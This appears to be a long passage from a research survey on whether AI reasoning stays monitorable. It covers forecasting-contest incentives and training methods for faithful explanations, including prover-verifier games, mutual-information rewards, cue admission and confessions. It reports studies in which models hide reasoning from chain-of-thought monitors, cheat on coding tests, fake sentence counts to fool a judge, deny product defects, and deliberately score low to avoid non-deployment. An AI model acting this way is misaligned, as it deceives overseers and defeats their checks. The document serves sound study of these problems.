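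Following an instruction is also easier than hiding a plan. AISI found that even Astra loses much of its control over longer stretches of reasoning. OpenAI had Astra secretly solve difficult mathematics problems while it worked on software, choosing problems that Astra could solve only by writing out its reasoning. A monitor that could read everything detected the secret work every time. OpenAI concludes that undetected misbehaviour may be largely limited to tasks that Astra can complete without a chain of thought. According to the LessWrong critique, however, a model may need to write some things down to carry out a plan, but none of them need be incriminating. The mathematics test can't settle this, because the work that Astra had to write out was the same work that the monitor was looking for.

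### An incentive to hide

A model that can control its chain of thought still needs a reason to conceal things there. In most of its tests of Astra, OpenAI supplied one by telling the model to avoid detection, so the tests mainly show what Astra can do when instructed. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses this limitation and says that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions overall. AISI made no claim about whether Astra evades monitors in practice.

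In one test, OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a decoy system and measured how often a monitor that read only the chain of thought caught the successful attacks. The monitor caught all of them when the researchers didn't mention it to Astra. It caught substantially fewer when they did, although they did not ask Astra to hide anything. A monitor that could also see the model's actions still caught every attack. In a separate test, the researchers asked Astra to answer questions wrongly on purpose, and mentioning the monitor made little difference.

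The LessWrong critique interprets the first result as evidence that Astra knows when it is doing something wrong and tries to conceal it. It adds that monitorability fell most in tests where the reasoning could count against the model, such as those involving destructive actions, but admits that this pattern doesn't rule out a purely capability-based explanation. The tests also differ in how much written reasoning they require, and a model that needs to write less would leave the largest gaps in its reasoning on tasks that are easiest to do without writing it out.

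OpenAI's reassurance also has a weakness, because some of its evidence that Astra is better aligned comes from monitoring the chain of thought. If Astra's reasoning reveals less, this monitoring will find fewer problems even if its behaviour hasn't improved. Evidence based on the model's actions doesn't have this problem.

Training could also have indirectly given models an incentive to make their private reasoning less revealing. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, points out that models now mix their reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AIs. Developers have to supervise many of these interactions, which makes it harder to separate the text they grade from the text they want to leave ungraded. This could affect agents that negotiate with rivals as much as agents that work with colleagues, since both learn from rewards for what they tell others.

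These studies compare different models, different amounts of thinking or different stages of training, but none varies whether the reward depends on beating another agent. We therefore can't tell from Astra's results whether a rival would make private reasoning more or less revealing.

A before-and-after comparison of a competing agent would be misleading because training can change how much a model discloses even without an opponent. Suppose a model mentions 40% of the hints it uses before debate training and 25% afterwards. If the same training without an opponent would have lowered the figure to 30%, competition accounts for only five of the 15 lost points. If training alone would have raised it to 45%, as the early gains in Anthropic's experiment suggest it might, competition lowered it by 20 points.

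## Contest rules that pay for sharing reasons

Forecasters in a tournament can protect a lead by withholding evidence, and when only the top places win prizes, they can improve their chances by reporting numbers they don't believe. Sempere and Lawsen propose several rule changes, some of which address only one of these problems.

### Honest numbers and shared evidence

One proposal is the lottery mentioned earlier, in which better scores earn more tickets and forecasters no longer gain by exaggerating. The number of extra tickets is hard to set. If a better score earns too few, entrants have little reason to do research and may as well copy the community's median, but too many make the contest nearly winner-take-all, so forecasters gain by exaggerating again. A lottery also can't stop people from exaggerating if they care more about being ranked first than about the money. Sempere and Lawsen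 suggest keeping the winners anonymous in that case, although organisers might then have to offer larger prizes.

These changes only address misreporting. In the earlier example, forecaster A knows a fact that makes an event 90% likely, and B, who doesn't know it, forecasts 50%. A still does better in the lottery by withholding the fact.

Team scoring addresses withholding by paying a group according to the accuracy of its combined forecast on a fixed set of questions. Suppose A and B form a team and the platform averages their forecasts. Their combined forecast is 70% if A stays silent, with an expected Brier score of 0.13. Sharing the fact lowers the expected score to 0.09, which benefits both. But if the organisers rank teams against each other, A still has a reason to hide the fact from other teams. Team scoring can also encourage misreporting. If B ignores A's evidence and stays at 50%,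 A helps the team most by reporting 100%, because that moves the average to 75%.

Organisers could also separate the people who gather information from those who make forecasts. Gatherers would earn votes from the forecasters who used their findings, and would have no forecasting lead to protect. Forecasters would lose less by voting for a gatherer than for a rival, but they would still gain if other forecasters never saw the best findings. Sempere and Lawsen suggest showing different findings to different forecasters, or asking forecasters which finding changed their minds.

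Votes reward gatherers for being convincing, so a gatherer might do well with false evidence. Rewarding gatherers for how much they improve a forecaster's score would avoid this. A gatherer who moved B from 50% to 90% with the true fact would expect to gain 0.16 points, while one who misled B into forecasting 10% would expect to lose 0.48.

In 2021, Sempere and Lawsen were also planning to test a score multiplier for useful comments. If judges considered a forecaster's comment useful, the platform would multiply the forecaster's score on that question, so a helpful-sounding comment would add little to the score if the forecast was poor.

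The multiplier works easily with an absolute score, because sharing doesn't lower that score. But if it multiplies A's lead over B, sharing reduces the lead to zero, so no multiplier can restore it. In a larger tournament where half of A's uninformed rivals read and believe the comment, A keeps half its lead, so sharing benefits A only if the multiplier is greater than two. Neither the multiplier nor the separation of roles stops forecasters from exaggerating to win a top prize.

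### Scoring each forecaster on the combined forecast

Sempere and Lawsen also propose a collaborative scoring rule, which makes each forecaster's reward depend partly on the accuracy of everyone's combined forecast:

S = α × Brier(own forecast) + β × Brier(aggregate) − γ × Brier(prior)

The aggregate is the combined forecast, and the prior is the organisers' own forecast. The weights α, β and γ determine how much each part counts. Lower scores are better. Forecasters can't change the prior, so it doesn't affect their choices and the table leaves it out. The table shows A's expected score when α and β are both 1 and the aggregate is a simple average.

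| What A does | Own forecast | Aggregate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the fact and reports 90% | 0.090 | 0.130 | 0.220 |
| Keeps the fact and reports 98% | 0.096 | 0.116 | 0.212 |
| Shares the fact, and both report 90% | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.180 |
| Reports 90% but misleads B into reporting 10% | 0.090 | 0.250 | 0.340 |

Sharing is the best choice because neither part of the score can have an expected value below 0.09. Misleading B now worsens A's score, whereas under a relative reward it would increase A's lead.

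But the rule doesn't always reward honest forecasts. If B remains uninformed, perhaps because it doesn't read A's comment, A's best report is 98%. Exaggerating makes A's own forecast slightly worse but improves the average by more. Sempere and Lawsen call the rule proper because a forecaster earns the best reward by achieving the best possible score both individually and for the group. The usual definition is stricter and requires that reporting one's true probability be best whatever others do.

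The rule rewards sharing more when there are many forecasters. If 99 others forecast 50%, A's own number hardly affects the average, so A's best report without sharing the fact is about 90.4%. Sharing the fact with all of them improves A's score by about 0.157, compared with 0.04 when B is the only other forecaster.

Suppose the organisers use a prior of 50%, set γ to 2 and pay $100 for each point by which S is below zero. If A stays silent and reports honestly, A can expect $28 and B can expect $12. If A shares the fact, each can expect $32, which raises the organisers' expected bill from $40 to $64. The organisers therefore can't fix the prize money in advance, which Sempere and Lawsen admit makes the rule unattractive to funders.

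Forecasters could also owe money. If both forecast 90% and the event doesn't happen, each owes $112. The organisers could prevent this by adding $150 to every payment, which would leave the incentives unchanged but cost much more.

A fixed prize would solve the budget problem but remove the incentive to share. Suppose A and B divide $100, each starting with $50 and gaining 50 cents for every hundredth of a point by which its S beats the other's. The aggregate and the prior contribute equally to both scores, so the split depends only on the difference between the forecasters' own Brier scores. A can expect $58 if it keeps the fact to itself and $50 if it shares it.

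Developers training AI agents don't have this budget problem, because a reward in reinforcement learning is just a number. But they could accidentally remove the incentive if the training procedure subtracts the average reward of the agents in a game from each agent's reward, because the shared part then cancels out in the same way.

The rule can also fail if agents care about rank. By sharing, A improves its score by 0.04 but loses a lead of 0.16. If A values a point of lead more than a quarter as much as a point of S, it will keep the fact to itself.

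Even when the rule works, it rewards A for moving B to the right number, whether or not A's explanation is faithful. Suppose A's evidence is an anonymous tip that B would dismiss. A could invent a more respectable argument for 90%, and if B believed it, A would get the same 0.18 as for sharing good evidence. It is also unclear how strongly AI agents would respond to such rewards, although a small sharing bonus nearly tripled the output of OpenAI's o3 in the company simulation described earlier.

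### How disclosure affects effort

Collaborative scoring raises B's expected payment by $20 for a fact that A found, so B might let A do the research. Innovation contests face the same problem, since contestants can learn from each other's work but may put in less effort if rivals can copy what they produce.

Boudreau and Lakhani (2015), in *“Open” disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, tested this on TopCoder, a platform for programming contests. They randomly assigned 733 people to three groups with similar levels of skill. Each group had two weeks to write a program that identified the segments making up genetic sequences, a problem supplied by Harvard Medical School. An automated system scored the programs on accuracy and speed. People in one group could see each other's scores but not each other's code. In another, everyone could read all submitted code immediately.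 The third group worked privately for the first week and openly for the second.

| | Hidden code | Hidden for the first week | Open code |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who submitted a program | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Programs submitted | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Different approaches tried | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Median final score | 13 | 24 | 11 |
| Best final score | 71 | 83 | 100 |

Open code reduced participation. Those who took part reported working 10 hours on average, compared with 14.1 in the hidden group, though only about 60% answered this question. They also reused each other's work extensively. Of the 33 people who submitted programs, 30 had looked at others' code, viewing about 34 programs each. They concentrated on the approaches that scored well, and their best program beat every program from the other groups. Their median program was no better than the hidden group's, so reuse mainly helped the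 strongest entries.

The drop in submissions may also be partly due to participants holding back their code. They normally submitted early versions to find out their scores, but in the open group, submitting also shared their code with everyone else. Boudreau and Lakhani suggest that some may have delayed submitting to avoid this. Others may have submitted less because they had already learned what worked by reading rivals' code.

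The open group also had different prizes. In the hidden group, the top five shared $1,000 each week, with $500 for first place. In the open group, the top five shared $500, with $250 for first place, and the other $500 went to the people whose code the top five said they had used. The smaller top prizes could have discouraged entry even without disclosure.

This payment for reuse resembles the proposal to pay information gatherers. The payment depended on winners honestly reporting whose work they had used. Crediting a rival didn't reduce a winner's prize for the program itself, but it could increase the rival's share of the reuse money. Boudreau and Lakhani do not report checking the credits against the code.

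The researchers ran each version of the contest only once, and they warn that open code won't always produce better results. Copying worked well here because participants converged on a good approach. If nobody had tried the best approach early on, the open group might have been less likely to find it. AI agents trained on each other's published solutions could face the same risk.

A contest's rules also determine whether entrants hear about each other's successes, even if nobody reveals how they succeeded. *Contests for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2016) studies contests for a single innovation that may be impossible. Hearing that nobody has succeeded makes entrants more pessimistic, so announcing results can discourage effort.

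Suppose two contestants can each attempt a problem twice. There is a 50% chance that the problem has a solution, in which case each attempt succeeds half the time. Each attempt costs $9 and the total prize is $100. Both contestants make a first attempt. The table shows how much a contestant whose first attempt failed can expect to win from a second. For contests in which the organisers announce successes, the figures apply if both first attempts failed.

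| Prize | Organisers announce successes | Organisers hide successes |
|---|---|---|
| First success wins everything | $7.50 | $6.25 |
| Everyone who succeeds shares equally | $7.50 | $10.42 |

If the contestants know that both first attempts failed, the chance that the problem has a solution falls to 20%. A second attempt is then worth $7.50, less than it costs, so both give up. When the organisers hide the results, a contestant knows only about its own failure and puts the chance at one in three. Hiding the results doesn't help under a winner-take-all prize, because a rival who has already succeeded will have won it. But if successful contestants share the prize, a second attempt is worth $10.42, so both keep trying. The chance that somebody finds the solution rises from 37.5% to about 47%.

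Hiding results and sharing the prize can together improve on a contest that announces results and gives the winner everything, but neither change does so alone. Halac and colleagues prove that, within a broad class of contests, the hidden contest with a shared prize is best when even an equal split among all contestants would justify further effort. The public winner-take-all contest is best when half the prize would not justify further effort, and it would also be best if everyone knew the problem had a solution.

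In this theory, contestants may be able to announce a success without revealing the solution. Halac and colleagues note that if contestants could prove a success only by handing over the solution, nobody in the hidden contest with a shared prize would do so. The rule that produces the most effort would therefore also keep the winning method private until the end. Such a rule makes more sense for a problem that needs only one solution than for a forecasting tournament, where the organisers want every entrant's forecast to be accurate.

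### Metaculus's bot tournaments

Metaculus's tournaments for forecasting bots require entrants to give reasons. Under the 2024 rules, a forecast counted only if the bot also posted a comment explaining it. Metaculus opened five to ten yes-or-no questions a day and closed each one after 24 hours. It hid the comments from other competitors until the question closed, so rivals could not use them in their own forecasts on that question. Metaculus then made the comments public, but did not score them.

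The delay lets A publish its fact without losing its lead on that question. Readers may still benefit, because a question can close for forecasting long before anyone knows the outcome. But B never corrects its forecast, so the average stays at 70% instead of rising to 90%.

The rules require less disclosure about how the bots work. Winners in 2024 had to provide either their code or a description of the bot. Metaculus chose not to require full disclosure of prompts and designs because it wanted people with proprietary methods to enter. Boudreau and Lakhani's results raise the same concern about participation.

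Metaculus' *Spring 2026 AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* (2026) also required a comment with every forecast. Bot makers had to be willing to share code or a description, and to let Metaculus inspect their code. For the summer tournament, Metaculus required them to complete a survey about their bots before receiving prizes. Such surveys can spread useful methods after a tournament, when sharing them can no longer hurt a maker's place in it. In the spring, 37 makers answered a question about what others should learn from their experience, and Metaculus published the answers.

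The bots are now nearly as accurate as professional forecasters. Metaculus compared the combined forecasts of the ten best bots with those of ten professionals, using a score where zero means the two teams did equally well. The bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a summer score of −0.26, and neither the change since spring nor the remaining gap was statistically significant. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reaches a similar conclusion about AI models and elite human forecasters on a separate benchmark.

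A team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08, much worse than the best ten. Some weaker bots might have forecast better if they had first seen the best bots' evidence, but others may have lacked the ability to use it.

Requiring comments makes bots publish reasons, but doesn't ensure that those reasons are faithful. Under the 2024 rules, a vague comment earned as much as an informative one, so the scoring gave makers no incentive to train their bots to write misleading comments or to make the comments revealing. A maker who wanted to protect a method could instruct the bot to leave it out of the comment, or have a second model write the comment after the first had chosen the number.

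In its spring analysis, Metaculus reports the bots' accuracy but doesn't test whether their comments reflect how the bots made their forecasts. The winning bot, GreeneiBot2, is not open source. Metaculus includes the maker's description of the bot but doesn't endorse any part of it as an explanation of the bot's success.

Many bots' forecasts would be hard to explain faithfully in a single comment. GreeneiBot2 combines the results of several runs, and the best open-source bot takes the median of forecasts from several models. If one run gives 60%, another 70% and a third 90%, a bot might submit 70%. A comment taken from the 70% run would explain that number but leave out the doubts and evidence that led the other runs to different answers.

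Metaculus's own bots use a simpler procedure. Their prompt instructs the model to consider how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and how the event might or might not occur. The model writes its probability last, so the rationale can influence the probability. But Metaculus's best bot in the spring used GPT-5.1 with a high level of reasoning, which can work out its answer in a private chain of thought before writing the rationale.

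Tournament organisers are well placed to test these comments because they can inspect the bots' code. They could remove one news article from a bot's research, run the bot again several times and see whether its average forecast changed. If the forecast fell from 80% to 55%, but the bot's original comments never mentioned what the article reported, those comments would have left out an important reason for the forecast.

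## Training methods that reward a model for explaining itself

Metaculus requires forecasting bots to post comments but doesn't score them. A developer can also reward explanations during training. But whoever scores an explanation usually can't see what produced the answer, so a convincing but made-up explanation may get as much reward as a true one. Researchers have tried several methods to address this problem, which differ in what text they reward and how they score it. Under each method, a model can still be rewarded for some unfaithful explanations.

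### Solutions that a weaker model can check

Rewarding a model only for correct answers can make its work harder to follow. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family this way on grade-school mathematics. The model began solving each problem several times, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

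The researchers addressed this with a prover-verifier game. A large model plays two provers, depending on its prompt, and a small model plays the verifier. Both provers try to convince the verifier, the helpful one with correct solutions and the sneaky one with wrong solutions. In each round, the verifier first learns to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, using problems with known answers. The provers then learn to convince it. The next round starts with a fresh verifier that also trains on both provers' earlier solutions.

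The reward depends on how far the verifier's score for a solution is above the average for that problem. If a solution scores 2 points above average, the helpful prover gets 2 if it is correct and −2 if it is wrong. These rewards are reversed for the sneaky prover. Any solution at or below the average gets −1, even if it is correct, so the helpful prover gains nothing from a correct solution that the verifier can't follow.

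Over several rounds, the helpful prover became more accurate, and the contractors judged its solutions faster and more reliably. By the end, its work was as easy to judge as the original model's, and its answers were much better. But the model trained only for correctness solved even more problems. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the figures as 80% for that model and 60% for the helpful prover. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax.

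Training was unstable when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, and a verifier as large as the prover led to accurate but illegible solutions. When the researchers dropped the two roles and rewarded only the verifier's score, the contractors showed no significant improvement, although this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

The game doesn't reward faithfulness, because a proof that the model constructs after finding the answer gets the same reward as the reasoning that found it. Kirchner and colleagues say that legibility doesn't depend on how the prover reached its answer. The game also trains a model, the sneaky prover, to deceive. Its errors became subtler, and the contractors in the same pilot study found them harder to spot.

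In this experiment, the solution was also the model's chain of thought. Kirchner and colleagues warn that training pressure on this text could lower accuracy and encourage a model to hide its intentions. They suggest letting one model reason freely and training a second to rewrite the first model's work for readers.

Kim and Lee built such a system with small models. The solver was right 57.0% of the time on its own and 56.9% after a translator model rewrote its solutions. The prover in an ordinary prover-verifier game was right 22.3% of the time, but it had no separate space to reason in, which may explain some of the gap. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check. They call a translation faithful if it keeps the solver's final answer, even if it replaces every step that led to the answer. By that definition, 99.8% of translations were faithful.

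Rewarding individual steps has a similar gap. *Monitorable Chart Reasoning Agents via Verifiable Process Rewards* (2026) rewards a model for naming the type of a chart, reconstructing the table behind it and deriving the answer. A reader can check each step, but the model could still get the answer directly from the chart and then write steps to match it.

### Reasoning that predicts the output

Bakker and Anwar, with Christos Louizos and David Krueger, reward the chain of thought for carrying information about what the model does next. They measure this with conditional mutual information:

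I(O; Z | X) = H(O | X) − H(O | X, Z)

X is the prompt, Z the chain of thought and O the output. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, so the formula gives the amount by which reading the chain of thought reduces uncertainty about the output. To estimate it, the researchers sample several chains of thought for the same prompt. The reward for one of them is

r = (1 / length of output) × [log P(output after this chain) − log (average P(output) after all the chains)]

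Suppose a model recommends one of two contractors, choosing each half the time, and its answer is a single token. If the model writes only that both look good in every chain of thought, it still has a 50% chance of naming either one, and the reward is log(0.5/0.5) = 0. Now suppose the model argues for the first contractor in two of four chains and for the second in the other two. It names the first contractor 99% of the time after arguing for it and 1% of the time after arguing for the second. The average across the four chains is 50%, so a chain that favors the first contractor and ends in that choice gets a reward of log(0.99/0.5), or about 0.68.

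The model being trained computes all these probabilities, so nobody has to label its behaviour as good or bad. The reward favours information about the output in general, which is useful because developers often don't know which kinds of misbehaviour they will need to look for. Training also doesn't involve a monitor, so the model can't learn to evade a particular one.

However, a model could maximise the reward with a private code. It might write "Let's see" before choosing the first contractor and "Let me think" before choosing the second, and a reader would learn nothing from either phrase. Bakker and Anwar therefore add a penalty when the probability of an output after a given chain of thought differs from its probability in the original model. The original model would name either contractor after "Let's see", so using the phrase to signal only the first would incur the penalty. They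 also cap the reward of the most informative quarter of chains, so that training concentrates on the rest.

They first tested the method on three models whose reasoning earlier training had made less revealing. One was GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model that they had trained to reason briefly. An AI judge scored its reasoning from 0 to 4 for completeness and readability, and the average on hard science questions had fallen from 3.79 to 3.48. The new training recovered 56% of this loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. But simply rewarding longer reasoning did about as well in this case.

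Length did not explain the other results. The second model had learned to cheat on coding tests while evading a monitor. The third had learned from invented documents to conceal product defects from customers and to expect a shutdown if a monitor caught it. The researchers also used harmful requests to train models that had not been taught to misbehave, and the table's last row gives one of those results. Balanced accuracy is the average of the monitor's accuracy on safe and unsafe responses, so guessing scores 50%.

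| Measure | Before | Trained for information | Trained for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding: model cheats | 86% | 27% | 64% |
| Coding: cheating that the monitor catches | 1% | 37% | 4% |
| Coding: model solves the task | 11% | 49% | 27% |
| Customer support: model denies a defect | 56% | 25% | 16% |
| Customer support: denials that the monitor catches | 40% | 93% | 39% |
| Harmful requests: monitor's balanced accuracy | 64% | 75% | 59% |

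The customer-support model trained for length denied fewer defects mainly because it refused to answer 67% of the time. On two other sets of harmful requests, training for information raised the monitor's balanced accuracy by about five points, while the chains of thought became slightly shorter.

In the coding test without the penalty against new codes, the monitor caught 55% of the cheating but raised false alarms on 20% of the honest attempts. With the penalty, it raised false alarms on 4%.

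Much of the improvement came from better behaviour rather than more open disclosure in the model's reasoning. Bakker and Anwar gave the coding model's new chains of thought to the version from before training and found that it could turn them into correct code. Training had mostly changed the plans the model wrote, which they call replacement. The monitor also caught more of the remaining cheating, though it still missed most of it. This increase is consistent with what they call revelation, where the model behaves as before but its reasoning discloses the behaviour.

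### Informative reasoning can still be unfaithful

A chain of thought can predict an answer perfectly without giving the reason for it. In the earlier example, Alice recommends the first contractor on a list because judges tend to accept the first name. If Alice, in its private reasoning, always praised the price of whichever contractor it was about to recommend, that reasoning would earn the full reward without mentioning the order of the list.

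It is even harder to get a model to disclose a bias that never varies with this method. If Alice named the first contractor 99% of the time whatever it had written, every chain of thought would earn log(0.99/0.99) = 0, including one that admitted the bias. The reward compares attempts at the same prompt, so it can't favour the disclosure of an influence that affects all of them equally. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, shows that monitoring requires some mutual information, but that the monitor must also be able to extract the information and interpret it correctly.

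Bakker and Anwar found some evidence that faithfulness improved. Before training, the coding model often described a general solution and then wrote a program that only produced the answers the tests expected. After training, its reasoning more often described the program it wrote. Cutting the reasoning short also changed the outcome more than before in the coding and customer-support tests, which suggests that the reasoning had more influence. Its influence did not increase in the tests with harmful requests, and the researchers call their analysis tentative.

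Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, avoid the problem of a constant bias by comparing different prompts. They add a cue, such as a professor's opinion, to a prompt. A second model, the simulator, reads the first model's reasoning and predicts what its answer would be without the cue. Training favours reasoning that makes this prediction correct, which rewards the model for admitting that a cue changed its answer and for not blaming a cue that had no effect. When a chain of thought misleads the simulator, the model rewrites it to acknowledge the cue and trains on the new version.

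This raised a monitor's score by 35 points on questions with cues, but the simulator's accuracy on more general variations of a question rose by only two points. The improvement also did not carry over to cues against an answer rather than for one. The models may therefore have learned to report a particular kind of influence rather than explain themselves in general.

### Teaching models to admit exploiting a reward

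In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) taught a small Llama model to admit when a cue had influenced its answer. They started with questions where a cue had changed the model's answer but its reasoning did not mention the cue. Claude 4 Sonnet edited the reasoning to acknowledge the influence, and the researchers trained the Llama model to imitate the edited versions. They then ran reinforcement learning with a faulty reward that favored the wrong answers the cues pointed to. This reward depended only on the answer, so admitting a cue's influence did not increase it.

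They compared this model with one that had no preparation and one that had learned to ignore cues. The table covers cues that did not appear in the preparatory training.

| | No preparation | Taught to ignore cues | Taught to admit using cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admits using cues, before reinforcement learning | 8% | 4% | 43% |
| Admits using cues, after reinforcement learning | 11% | 1% | 94% |
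| Responses that exploit a cue without admitting it, after reinforcement learning | 88% | 99% | 6% |

All three models ended up following the cues almost every time. In the Anthropic experiment described earlier, models that learned to exploit hints rarely mentioned them. The Llama model probably differed because it already tended to write about cues. If attempts that discussed a cue were more likely to follow it, the faulty reward would have reinforced the discussion along with the answer.

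But the admissions are less informative than the 94% suggests. By the end of training, every answer followed a cue, so a model that always admitted influence would have scored 100%. Turpin and colleagues checked earlier stages of training, when some answers were still independent of the cue. The balanced accuracy of the admissions peaked at 77% and later fell to 57%, not far above chance, as the model came to admit influence almost every time. The admissions also became less specific. Early on, the model often named the answer it would otherwise have given, but later it tended to mention only that there was a hint.

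The model also sometimes claimed to have hints on ordinary questions. Turpin and colleagues warn that on harder tasks, where a model has to reason its way to an exploit, teaching it to write about exploits could lead it to find more of them. Teaching admission worked better only once the faulty reward made exploitation hard to prevent. Before that, the model taught to ignore cues had fewer undisclosed exploits than the model taught to admit using them, at 2.5% compared with 6%.

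### Confessions

Turpin and colleagues put the admission in the chain of thought. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes putting it in a separate report. A version of GPT-5 Thinking answers the user, then receives a system message requesting a confession. The model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, says whether it followed each one and notes anything it was unsure about. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score never changes the reward for the answer. A model that cheated can therefore get additional reward for admitting it without losing any reward it got for the answer.

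Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the average probability that the model broke an instruction and did not confess was 4.4%. This seems to be a share of all attempts, not just those in which it misbehaved. If so, a model that misbehaved in 20% of attempts would fail to confess about a fifth of its misbehaviour.

The confession judge has no list of correct answers and can be fooled. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that honesty can still earn the most reward because a true admission is easy to prove. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a coding task and a 50% chance of tricking the tests, so tricking them earns more. Suppose also that falsely denying the trick would fool the confession judge half the time. An honest confession might convince the judge 90% of the time, because the model can show exactly how it tricked the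 tests, so confessing earns more than denying.

OpenAI trained a model with a weak judge that scored both its answers and its confessions. One task was to write a letter that alternated between sentences of 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, so the model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of the wrong length. The judge became worse at detecting bad answers as training went on, but the model's confessions improved until it admitted nearly all its failures.

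The argument is weaker for misconduct that is hard to explain. If the judge has a 1% chance of noticing a subtle manipulation but a 5% chance of misunderstanding an honest account of it and marking it down, the model can expect a higher reward for staying silent. A model could also confess to a minor fault, such as a missed formatting rule, and leave out a serious one.

Confessions are also more reliable about what a model did than about why it did it. In one of Barak and colleagues' tests, the model saw a notice that OpenAI would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. Confessions on this test appeared to get worse after training. In most of the failed confessions, the model admitted submitting wrong answers but didn't say it did so to stay under the limit.

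A monitor given the confession instead of the chain of thought was often worse at detecting the influence of a hint or bias, though in some tests confessions helped. A confession's fixed format also makes it less likely to reveal a problem that nobody thought to ask about. The main advantage of confessions is that they worked even when the model wrote no chain of thought, so they may remain useful if future models reason less in text.

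### Should developers train reasoning or leave it alone?

Bakker and Anwar propose adding a stage of training for monitorability, much as developers already train models to be safe. The opposing view is that a model's reasoning is useful evidence because nobody has trained it to look a certain way. OpenAI compares reasoning that hasn't been trained this way to private thought, because the model learns that it won't be penalized for anything it writes there. A developer can then use the chain of thought to test whether other training worked, but the test is less useful if the model has been trained for it.

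Both sides want to avoid penalising a model for what it admits in its reasoning, which in OpenAI's earlier experiment taught an agent to cheat without revealing it there. They disagree about whether leaving the reasoning out of the reward is enough to keep it revealing. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that training on outputs alone can make reasoning less revealing, and Astra became harder to monitor without any known direct pressure on its reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor* predicts that monitoring will keep getting harder even if everyone tries to preserve it. If that is right, leaving reasoning out of the reward will preserve less and less evidence for monitors to use.

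Nobody has shown that training for information would work on a model like Astra. Bakker and Anwar used smaller models and did not test whether the gains persist after further training or under deliberate attempts at evasion. A model that can reach an answer without writing anything could learn to add reasoning that predicts the answer but had no part in producing it. However, Bakker and Anwar found that the compressed model gained no meaningful extra control over its reasoning once they accounted for length, which is some reassurance that the training doesn't teach concealment.

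A developer could save a copy of the model before the extra training and test both versions. If the trained model's reasoning became more reassuring while its behaviour stayed the same, the developer would have reason to distrust that reasoning. Confessions offer another compromise, because the reward applies to a separate text instead of the chain of thought, though it could still influence the chain of thought indirectly.

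### Explaining when a rival is listening

None of the methods described here has been tested on agents that lose reward when a rival reads their explanations. The prover-verifier game comes closest, but the judge never sees the two provers' solutions side by side, and neither prover can exploit the other's work. The other methods train a single model with no opponent.

Competition would change the incentives when the rewarded explanation is public. If forecaster A is rewarded for its lead over B, it loses 0.16 by sharing its fact, so the bonus for a public explanation must be larger than that to make sharing worthwhile. Even then, A would do better with an explanation that earned the bonus without helping B. The mutual-information reward would allow this, because "the evidence points to 90%" predicts A's forecast perfectly but contains none of the evidence.

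Rewarding A for a report that only the overseer sees should remove this disadvantage. This is an inference from how the rewards work, since none of these studies tests it. A would keep its lead and also receive the bonus. B would still forecast 50%, but an overseer who had read A's report could use A's forecast of 90% instead of the 70% average of the two. The organisers could publish the report later, as Metaculus does with bots' comments.

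A private report could also help in debate. In the mathematics experiment, Bob, the critic, could earn a reward of 0.375 by inventing an error that won three votes. Under OpenAI's design, Bob could then earn more by telling the overseer that it had found nothing wrong. The report wouldn't need the word limit on Bob's critiques, since the judge wouldn't read it.

However, the overseer would have to keep the confession from the judge. If it used the confession to correct the verdict, Bob would lose the 0.375, so the bonus would have to be larger than that to make honesty worthwhile. If it left the verdict alone, it would learn that Bob was bluffing, but training would still reward him for inventing the error.
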